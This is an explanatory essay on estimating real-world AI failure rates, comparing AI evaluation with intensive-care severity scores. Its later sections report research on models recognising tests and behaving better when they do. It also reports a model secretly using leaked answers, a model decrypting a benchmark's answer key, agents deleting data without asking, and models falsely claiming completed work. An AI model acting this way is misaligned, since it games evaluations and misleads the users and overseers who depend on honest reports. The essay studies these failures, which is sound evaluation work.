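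Coding agents are harder to simulate because they use tools that read and change files, and an unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems. OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This model can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of past responses. To test realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

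Simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of the model's real internal use then showed increases "of similar magnitude". This comes closest to a successful forecast of later behavior, though the system card gives no figures for the comparison.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for such serious actions and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference is too large to be chance, but Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The reduction was similar after excluding tasks in which either model showed such signs. OpenAI presents the result as a signal about risk inside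 the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose work differs from its employees'.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside evaluators cannot replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in production.

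The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. This is surprisingly good for chats that were two to three years old. The WildChat forecasts were less useful for choosing between models. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

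*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Estimates this imprecise can distinguish a problem that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they can't show whether a rate of 20 per 100,000 has doubled.

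Estimates from WildChat were least accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that was not done. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That figure can't be on the same scale as their average error factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, because six of those eight are the agentic ones. The gap is clearly large, but its size is uncertain.

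Outsiders also cannot see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error factor for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning expressed doubt.

### Why agreement on a ranking is not enough

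Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model replied to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97 and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

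The agreement is striking because the methods are so different. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in serious situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as giving in too easily to users, in which case both methods measure everyday quality and reveal little about serious misbehaviour.

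Neither explanation would turn the scores into failure rates. Suppose an audit flags 1%, 2% and 3% of the replies from three models. Their real failure rates might be 10, 20 and 30 per 100,000, or 10, 500 and 4,000 per 100,000. The models rank in the same order either way, so the rank correlation between audit scores and real failure rates is 1 in both cases. Petri can't be used to check the level of risk, because its scenarios are deliberately provocative and have no natural frequency in real use.

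Sheahan and Carroll found weaker agreement when they compared WildChat with production instead of with another test. They ranked OpenAI's models within each category of misbehaviour, once by the WildChat rate and once by the production rate, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. This is not strictly comparable with the 0.97, because ranking at most five models from one company on one fault at a time is harder than ranking 11 models from several companies on overall behaviour. Still, the 0.97 can't replace a comparison with production, even if the aim is only to rank models.

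Another weakness is that the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour replies from other OpenAI models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They got nearly the same ranking with a second judge, o3, but it is also from OpenAI. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may predict behaviour better for OpenAI's models than for others. Only the other companies could check this, by comparing the predictions with their own private traffic.

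## How can risk be estimated when the harm is rare or has not been observed?

OpenAI's deployment simulation can't measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, and some feared harms have never happened. A clean test record is weak evidence about such cases. If a system fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after *n* clean tests is about 3/*n*.

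After 100,000 clean tests, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that sends a billion replies a day would produce 30,000 failures daily. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean tests, and one failure in 3 million tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million.

Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in trials. If none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to assign frequencies can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/*n* is an upper limit, not a best estimate.

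The rule also assumes the tests are a random sample of real use. Running 100 prompts 1,000 times each gives 100,000 results but covers only 100 of the things users might ask.

### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed by making failures more frequent and then correcting the estimate for that increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a particular request.

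They first showed why one reply per request is not enough. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When each model generated its most likely words, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to every request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

To avoid drawing so many replies, they made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity as it wrote. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and gave each harmful reply a weight:

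weight = probability of the reply from the real model / probability of the reply from the unsafe version

The estimated risk is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies sampled. Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10. If every harmful reply is 1,000 times less likely from the real model, each one has a weight of 0.001. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the real model would probably have produced no harmful ones.

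Angell and colleagues found that their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. But 10,000 replies can't confirm a probability much below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 tries. The paper also reports far smaller probabilities, including one of about 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4, which no feasible number of ordinary replies could confirm.

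That tiny figure was for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. A reworded request for ways to "belittle" someone had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high. The researchers picked the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so the gap is larger than a typical one. Still, an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

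The method needs access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It also depends on a reliable judge of harm and on an unsafe version that produces the same kinds of harmful reply as the real model. If the real model fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, a small sample will probably not include that failure.

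The same idea works for questions instead of replies. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, tests more of those, and reweights the results. For models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of questions, it estimated the failure rate with a standard error of about 1% of that rate. To match that precision, plain random sampling would need about 10 million questions at a failure rate of 0.1% and 100 million at 0.01%.

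A precise estimate can still describe the wrong population. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models write extremely long or repetitive replies, which waste computing power. They began with random prompts, kept those that led to the worst replies, generated similar prompts and repeated the process. If they kept the worst tenth three times, and a fifth of the final prompts led to replies extreme enough to count, the estimated probability would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

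This method needs as few as 200 tests and no access to the model's weights. But the prompts are strings of word fragments that a formula picks from another language model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which other model supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their probabilities for comparing models under identical conditions, and state that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

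### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach uses the worst results of a small test to predict the worst results of a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query leads to a given bad output. The largest of these probabilities tends to rise as people send more queries, and extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests how it grows.

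If we write the largest probability as 10⁻ᵏ, the pattern is that *k* shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing the bad output (*k* = 3) and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance (*k* = 2). Then *k* shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of queries | *k* | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
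| 1,000 (tested) | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest-risk queries in the test, so one unusual query could change the forecast considerably.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast the largest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. These forecasts were for one harmful answer in its exact wording, which usually has a tiny probability. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a key ingredient, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

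The "deployments" in this study were larger samples of queries written by the same AI model that wrote the test queries. The results therefore support extrapolating from few queries to many, but not from test queries to real ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. They also did not test forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test, but popular services receive billions of queries a day.

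Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their own estimates and found that it worked well on unseen requests. They had randomly split one collection of reworded requests into a test part and a "deployment" part, which guaranteed that the two were alike.

### Weighting failures by how often requests occur

Evaluators who have only a benchmark score can at least account for how often users make the requests it covers. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, propose multiplying the failure rate on the test by the prevalence of such requests:

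estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and the prevalences from WildChat, the public collection of conversations.

The table in the main text of their paper contains an error. It gives violence and extremism an estimated frequency of 1.15% and sexual content 0.12%, neither of which follows from the formula. The appendix shows that the refusal rates and results for these two categories are in each other's rows, while the prevalences are correct. The corrected figures are:

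| Category | Failure rate on the test | Share of WildChat | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The correction matters to anyone deciding which problem to work on first. The faulty table shows failures involving violence and extremism as about ten times as common as those involving sexual content, when the estimate is the reverse.

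Yu and colleagues describe these estimates as a demonstration and did not compare them with observed failures. The rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 allow a rough check of the approach. Multiplying the model's failure rates on OpenAI's own test by the WildChat prevalences gives the following forecasts, again per 100,000.

| Category | Failure rate on OpenAI's test | Forecast | Observed in ChatGPT |
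|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.65 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 8.0 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 134 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 397 | 110.2 |

The forecasts correctly identify the most and least common failures, but they are too high or too low by factors of about 4 to 10. This is a harsh check, because OpenAI's test is meant to be hard, the two sources define the categories differently, and the WildChat conversations are old. But an outside evaluator would face the same mismatches, and reweighting cannot correct for them.

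Estimates of total harm also depend on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues also tested chatbots on mental health conversations with American teenagers and estimated each model's total potential harm. For scenarios involving a suicide attempt with injury, the total for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, although both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The totals differed because the calculation assigned 59% of the conversations to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. Dividing each total by the number of conversations reverses the order, giving about 0.34 units of potential harm per conversation for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. A public health agency might need the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot would need the figure per conversation.

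### From a failure rate to a sum of money

Yu and colleagues also show how an evaluator might include the severity of failures. They estimate what a medium-sized platform could owe each year for copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo, assuming 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries.

| Step | Assumption | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10 per user per day | 3.65 million |
| Attempts to get round the safeguards | 1% of queries | 36,500 |
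| Model reproduces protected material | 0.6% of attempts | 219 |
| Violation leads to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% of violations | 0.44 |
| Cost | $31,591 per case | about $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues round every factor to a whole or half power of ten and get a result of $10,000. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration, and three of the factors show why it can't be more than that.

The 1% is the share of WildChat conversations containing well-known jailbreak prompts, instructions meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright. If one in 50 involved copyright, the estimate would fall from $14,000 to about $280. The estimate also leaves out users who ask for protected text without a jailbreak.

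The 0.2% comes from dividing about 3,900 federal copyright lawsuits a year by roughly 2 million takedown notices. But a copyright holder who sends a notice has already found the violation, while most copied passages in private chats probably go unnoticed. The share of violations that lead to a lawsuit could therefore be much lower than 0.2%.

The cost per case, by contrast, is too low. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median award and gives little weight to the largest ones. Calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution, the spread reported in the paper implies an ordinary average of about $400,000, which would raise the annual liability to roughly $180,000.

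Only the 0.6% comes from a benchmark, and at least three of the other numbers are more doubtful. Running the benchmark on ten times as many prompts would barely improve the estimate, and it would help much more to find out how many jailbreaks concern copyright.

### Asking experts to fill the gaps

For some harms, nobody has data on most of the steps between a benchmark score and the damage, so the research organisation SaferAI asks experts to estimate them. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), found little earlier work connecting benchmarks to risk assessment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for relying on expert judgement.

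Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. In each model, the expected damage per year is a product:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the model divides the attack into steps, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies together each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

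Small changes to each factor compound quickly in such a product. Five steps with a 50% chance of success each give an overall chance of 3.1%. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the overall chance is 7.8%. If it also increases the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage by a fifth each, expected damage rises to 4.3 times its original level. An expert who overestimates every factor by a fifth would estimate the same increase even if AI had changed nothing.

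The most thoroughly studied of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small companies by organised criminals, who lock a company's data, threaten to publish it and demand payment. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, using past incidents, published statistics and a review by a cybersecurity expert. Nine experts then estimated ten factors again, assuming the attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given level of difficulty.

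The tasks came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers assigned one benchmark to each factor and chose five tasks from it as difficulty levels, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and an explanation. The experts then discussed their disagreements and made all their estimates again.

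A computer simulation combined the experts' answers. In each run, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Many runs produced a distribution of yearly damage instead of a single figure.

The study based its estimate for AI at the time mainly on two scores, 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench and 12.5% for an OpenAI coding agent on BountyBench. Expected damage was higher with AI at that level than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task. The experts' uncertainty also grew, and their ranges allowed for a small chance of extremely high damage. Both scores are more than a year old, so the estimate based on them does not describe the models of late 2026.

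### Language models in place of experts

Collecting the human estimates for one scenario took so much work that Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight, asking it to answer as five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

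Two of the nine models produced the odd result that AI available at the time reduced the risk. Murray and colleagues trace part of this to the ranges that the language model gave. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attackers, with a range from 1 to 100 and an average of 23.5. If the language model then gives a best guess of 12 with AI, with a narrower range of 8 to 16, the average is 12. The expected number of attackers almost halves even though the best guess rises by a fifth.

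Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models made reasonable forecasts of future events, which researchers can later check against what happened. Those results give some reason to trust the method, but they don't show that a language model can estimate ransomware damage, for which good records are scarce. Agreement with the nine human experts doesn't show this either, since they could all be wrong in the same direction.

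### Are two benchmarks enough?

Critics of the method object that scores on two benchmarks reveal little about a model's likely impact, especially to experts who have seen what else it can do. They would rather give experts a full description of the model and ask them directly how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts can then allow for effects that the product leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and companies improving their defences after losing money to attacks.

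The SaferAI researchers accept that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main weakness of their current models, and they plan to add more realistic tests and incident records. They argue that the narrow questions are easier for experts to answer. With a broad question, two experts may disagree only because they have imagined different attacks. Separate estimates also show which factor is responsible for the risk, and this helps defenders decide where to spend money.

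This is a good defence of the method as a way to locate disagreements, but a weaker defence of the totals it produces. The researchers are unsure whether the accuracy gained by asking narrow questions remains after the answers are multiplied together. Critics add that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about the formula, which the organisers chose.

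Asking the same experts to estimate yearly damage directly would show whether the two approaches agree, but only records of attacks could show which is more accurate. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with such records. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and note that no objective data link a benchmark score to the change in any of their factors.

### What developers and regulators ask for

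AI companies mostly avoid estimating the risk of rare or unobserved harms by setting thresholds for capabilities instead. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as if-then rules, in which a company tests a model for a dangerous ability and adds safeguards if it finds one. OpenAI, for instance, has defined one threshold as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A company can apply such a rule without estimating how many people would try to create these threats, how many would succeed or how many people would be harmed.

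That is reasonable before anyone has good estimates, since a company can decide that a model needs stronger safeguards without knowing the exact probability of an attack. But as Murray and colleagues point out, a company that never measures the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from "systemic risks", the Code's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The estimate can be a qualitative rating, such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros.

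Only a numerical risk estimate can be calibrated. If a company forecasts that each of 50 models has a 1% to 3% chance of an incident per year, regulators can expect 0.5 to 1.5 incidents a year and compare that with the actual number. They can't calculate an expected number from a rating of "moderate", so they couldn't use incident records to measure how wrong the rating was.

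## Where does the comparison between intensive care scores and AI evaluation fail?

Researchers check a severity score in the same way, by comparing the number of incidents with a forecast. In intensive care, a score gives a realistic risk only where someone has compared its predictions with outcomes in the patients concerned. AI systems differ from patients in ways that often make this comparison harder, but several of these differences also make it more necessary.

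### Death needs no grader

Hospitals may disagree about which deaths to count, for instance after a transfer, but not about whether a patient has died. Whether an AI reply counts as a failure depends on a definition, which a grader has to apply to each reply. In large studies the grader is usually another language model.

The grader's instructions can change the result greatly. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had GPT-5.4 mark models' replies for signs that the model had recognised a test. It marked them once from 0 to 3, choosing the lower mark when in doubt, and once from 0 to 100. Among replies from versions of the open model Olmo 3 with further training after the initial stage, about 3–6% got a mark above zero on the short scale and 57–67% did on the long one. Heidari and colleagues report that their main findings hold on either scale,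 but those findings don't depend on the overall rate, and anyone who wanted that rate would have to decide which scale was right.

Even a clear definition leaves the grader's mistakes. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 uses, and a grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of good replies. In 100,000 uses, it would produce these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
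| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | **1,089** | **98,911** | **100,000** |

The reported failure rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false alarms. If a new model halved the number of real failures, the number of flags would fall by only 4%.

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

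Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is right. But if the evaluator believes the false alarm rate is 0.9%, the answer is 0.21%, and at 1.1% it is negative. Measuring the false alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would mean checking about 150,000 good replies by hand. Having people check the 1,089 flagged replies is much less work. They would find the 90 real failures among them but miss the 10 that weren't flagged.

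This difference strengthens the lesson from intensive care, because the observed-to-expected ratio depends on knowing the observed count, which an AI evaluator has to establish first.

### Models can recognise a test

Hospital staff can distort the records behind a severity score, but the illness does not respond to the scoring. A language model reads the test and may respond to being tested, since many tests look nothing like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests and 5.38% of those from real use.

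Most of the tests seem to have been recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations that the detector mislabelled as tests came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models separated 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use less completely. The AUC, here the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The result also depends on how researchers ask, because questions that drew out one model's ability could leave another performing near chance. Li and colleagues therefore chose a separate set of questions for each model.

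These studies measure what a model can detect when asked. Models recognize tests less often without prompting. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test (a test for unwanted goals or dishonest conduct) in 1.2–26.8% of transcripts from such tests and in 0.018% of production conversations. Mentioning a test may not change how a model behaves.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

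Heidari and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed. Earlier in 2026 the effects seemed small. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, it found "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In June, Anthropic again reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors.

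A small experiment in November found a much larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two versions of Claude Fable in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. When peralice added one line telling the models that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice tested only one environment and calls the work very tentative. peralice also told the models about the test outright, whereas in most evaluations a model would have to infer it.

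If the pattern is real, a correction factor measured on one model can be badly wrong for another. We can treat the attempts with the added line as a test and those without it as real use. Fable 5.1 then cheats 1.08 times as often in use as in the test. Applying that factor to Fable 5.2's test rate of 7% predicts a rate of 7.5% in use, but the actual rate was 34%.

Other models differ as widely. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports Neo Research's scores for how often models recognised a test scenario and adjusted their responses. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%. The researchers attributed V4 Pro's lower score to weaker reasoning.

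A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, because it may treat the requests as unreal and agree to things it would refuse in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 models whose weights anyone can download. Presenting requests as hypothetical lowered the rate of outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Of 140 effects of framing on a set of harmful requests, 21 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

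In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic reports translating the internal activity of an early version into text. In some transcripts, the text described a fake setting and a test of whether the model would refuse, but the model wrongly complied. In others, the text described a test that the model never mentioned, and the model behaved well.

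For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that such readouts linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Evaluators would need both to correct a score using the 43% figure.

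Discarding the transcripts that mention a test would not solve the problem, because a model can adjust its behavior without mentioning the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) more often in test-like settings. After they removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, the gap between test-like and ordinary settings was still 7.0 percentage points. In a smaller model, it was 65.3 points. The researchers trained the models to behave this way, so the result shows that silent adjustment is possible but not that it is common.

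If a model can recognize that it is being tested, its score may reflect behavior that occurs only in tests, which makes records from real use more valuable. Recalibration, as used in medicine, is also less likely to work for AI, because a correction fitted to one model may fail on the next.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. The model's score can then rise without the model performing any better in actual use. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of task, and 20 of the 100 test items were in its training data. If it gets all 20 of those right and 60% of the other 80, it scores 68%. A buyer relying on that score would expect the model to fail on 32% of new tasks of this kind, but it would fail on 40%.

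Medical researchers know this error as testing a model on the patients used to fit it. The SAPS II team avoided it by holding back some patients' records for validation. They knew which records they had held back, but outsiders can rarely inspect an AI model's training data.

Artificial Analysis found that scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience differed by only 0.2 points, which suggests that contamination did little to inflate scores on that test. The result does not apply to other benchmarks, particularly older ones whose answers have been online for years.

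Answers can also leak during the test. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the supplied files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic chose tasks with a leak, so this figure does not measure how much leaks inflate ordinary benchmark scores.

Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which the effect on the score was tiny. After ordinary searching failed on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. This succeeded on 2 of 1,266 problems, and 16 more attempts failed.

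The lesson from intensive care still applies despite contamination, because the remedy in both fields is to test on cases that were not used in fitting.

### One model, many users

Patients in the same ICU share staff and sometimes infections, so their deaths are not fully independent. But a mistake in one unit does not reach a hundred other units on the same day. One AI model can serve millions of people, and a faulty update can affect all of them at once.

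Two imaginary systems, each with 10,000 uses a day, have the same average failure rate:

| | Steady system | Two-state system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on 99 days out of 100 | 100 a day (1%) | 50 a day (0.5%) |
| Failures on the remaining day | 100 (1%) | 5,050 (50.5%) |
| **Average failure rate** | **1%** | **1%** |

Over a long period, a forecast of 1% is perfectly calibrated for both systems. A firm that can correct 200 errors a day can manage the steady system, but the other will one day leave it with 4,850 errors it has no time to fix.

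A 30-day trial could easily miss the difference, because the chance that it includes no bad day is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The evaluator would then report a failure rate of about 0.5% from 300,000 uses, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, even though the true average is 1%. This margin is too small because it is calculated as if every use were independent, when the trial has a sample of only 30 days for estimating how often bad days occur.

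Failures at OpenAI have also occurred together, though in a milder way. When the faked searches known as calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, every user who moved to that model was exposed to them.

The lesson from intensive care is incomplete here. A calibrated average is enough to estimate the number of failures in a year, but planning for the worst day also requires knowing how failures cluster.

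### Attackers and new versions

Some users deliberately look for requests that defeat a model's safeguards. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If that person then publishes a prompt that works reliably, others can copy it and succeed on their first attempt, so the failure rate in use rises even though the model has not changed.

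Attackers can also reach users who have no bad intentions through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of such attacks. This result helps a buyer compare models, but the risk in use also depends on how many attacks people encounter and how the attackers adapt.

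Anthropic also found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. That finding covers only the search up to the model's release and doesn't estimate the probability that someone will find one later. Upcoding by hospital staff is a weak counterpart to jailbreaking, but it changes the number of predicted deaths, while an attack on a model causes actual failures.

Models also change much faster than severity scores. Twelve years separated SAPS II from SAPS 3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and the card for Fable 5.1 followed 84 days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version 69 days after that. Safeguards can also change between model releases. A changelog from two days after the Fable 5 card already refers to the "initial version" of one set of safeguards.

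This pace makes rare failures difficult to study. If one request in 1,000 failed, a firm with 1,000 requests a day would need 200 days to collect the 200 failures suggested for a calibration curve. A firm that started with Fable 5 and always moved to the newest version would have changed models twice by then. If one request in ten failed, collecting 200 failures would take two days, and the main limit would be the time it takes to check the answers.

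Attackers and turnover both strengthen the case for continued monitoring after release. They also make it less likely that one firm can collect enough outcome data before the fit is out of date.

### What AI evaluators can do that doctors cannot

AI evaluation arguably has advantages that hospitals lack, such as being able to repeat a test on the same model. If 20 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% die, doctors can't treat the same patients again to find out whether chance or some hidden difference between them decided who died.

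A law firm can give a model the same 100 requests 20 times each. If each request fails about four times, the failures are largely random, and comparing several answers may catch many of them. If 20 requests fail every time and the rest never do, repetition won't help, and the firm should give that kind of request to a lawyer.

AI evaluators can change one thing and keep everything else the same, as peralice did by adding one line to the prompt. They can also try a new model on old cases before anyone depends on it, as OpenAI did with its replays. When SAPS II overestimated deaths in Europe, intensive care researchers could not rerun the 1991 admissions with modern treatment to see how much of the error came from better care.

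Replays also reduce test recognition, because they start from real users' messages. On all three measures that Williams and colleagues used, test awareness in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in production.

That result came from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. Li and colleagues found that a conversation keeps traces of the model that wrote its earlier replies. Those traces accounted for 8.4–11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, and regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove them. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family as the model being tested, but an outside evaluator may not have those conversations.

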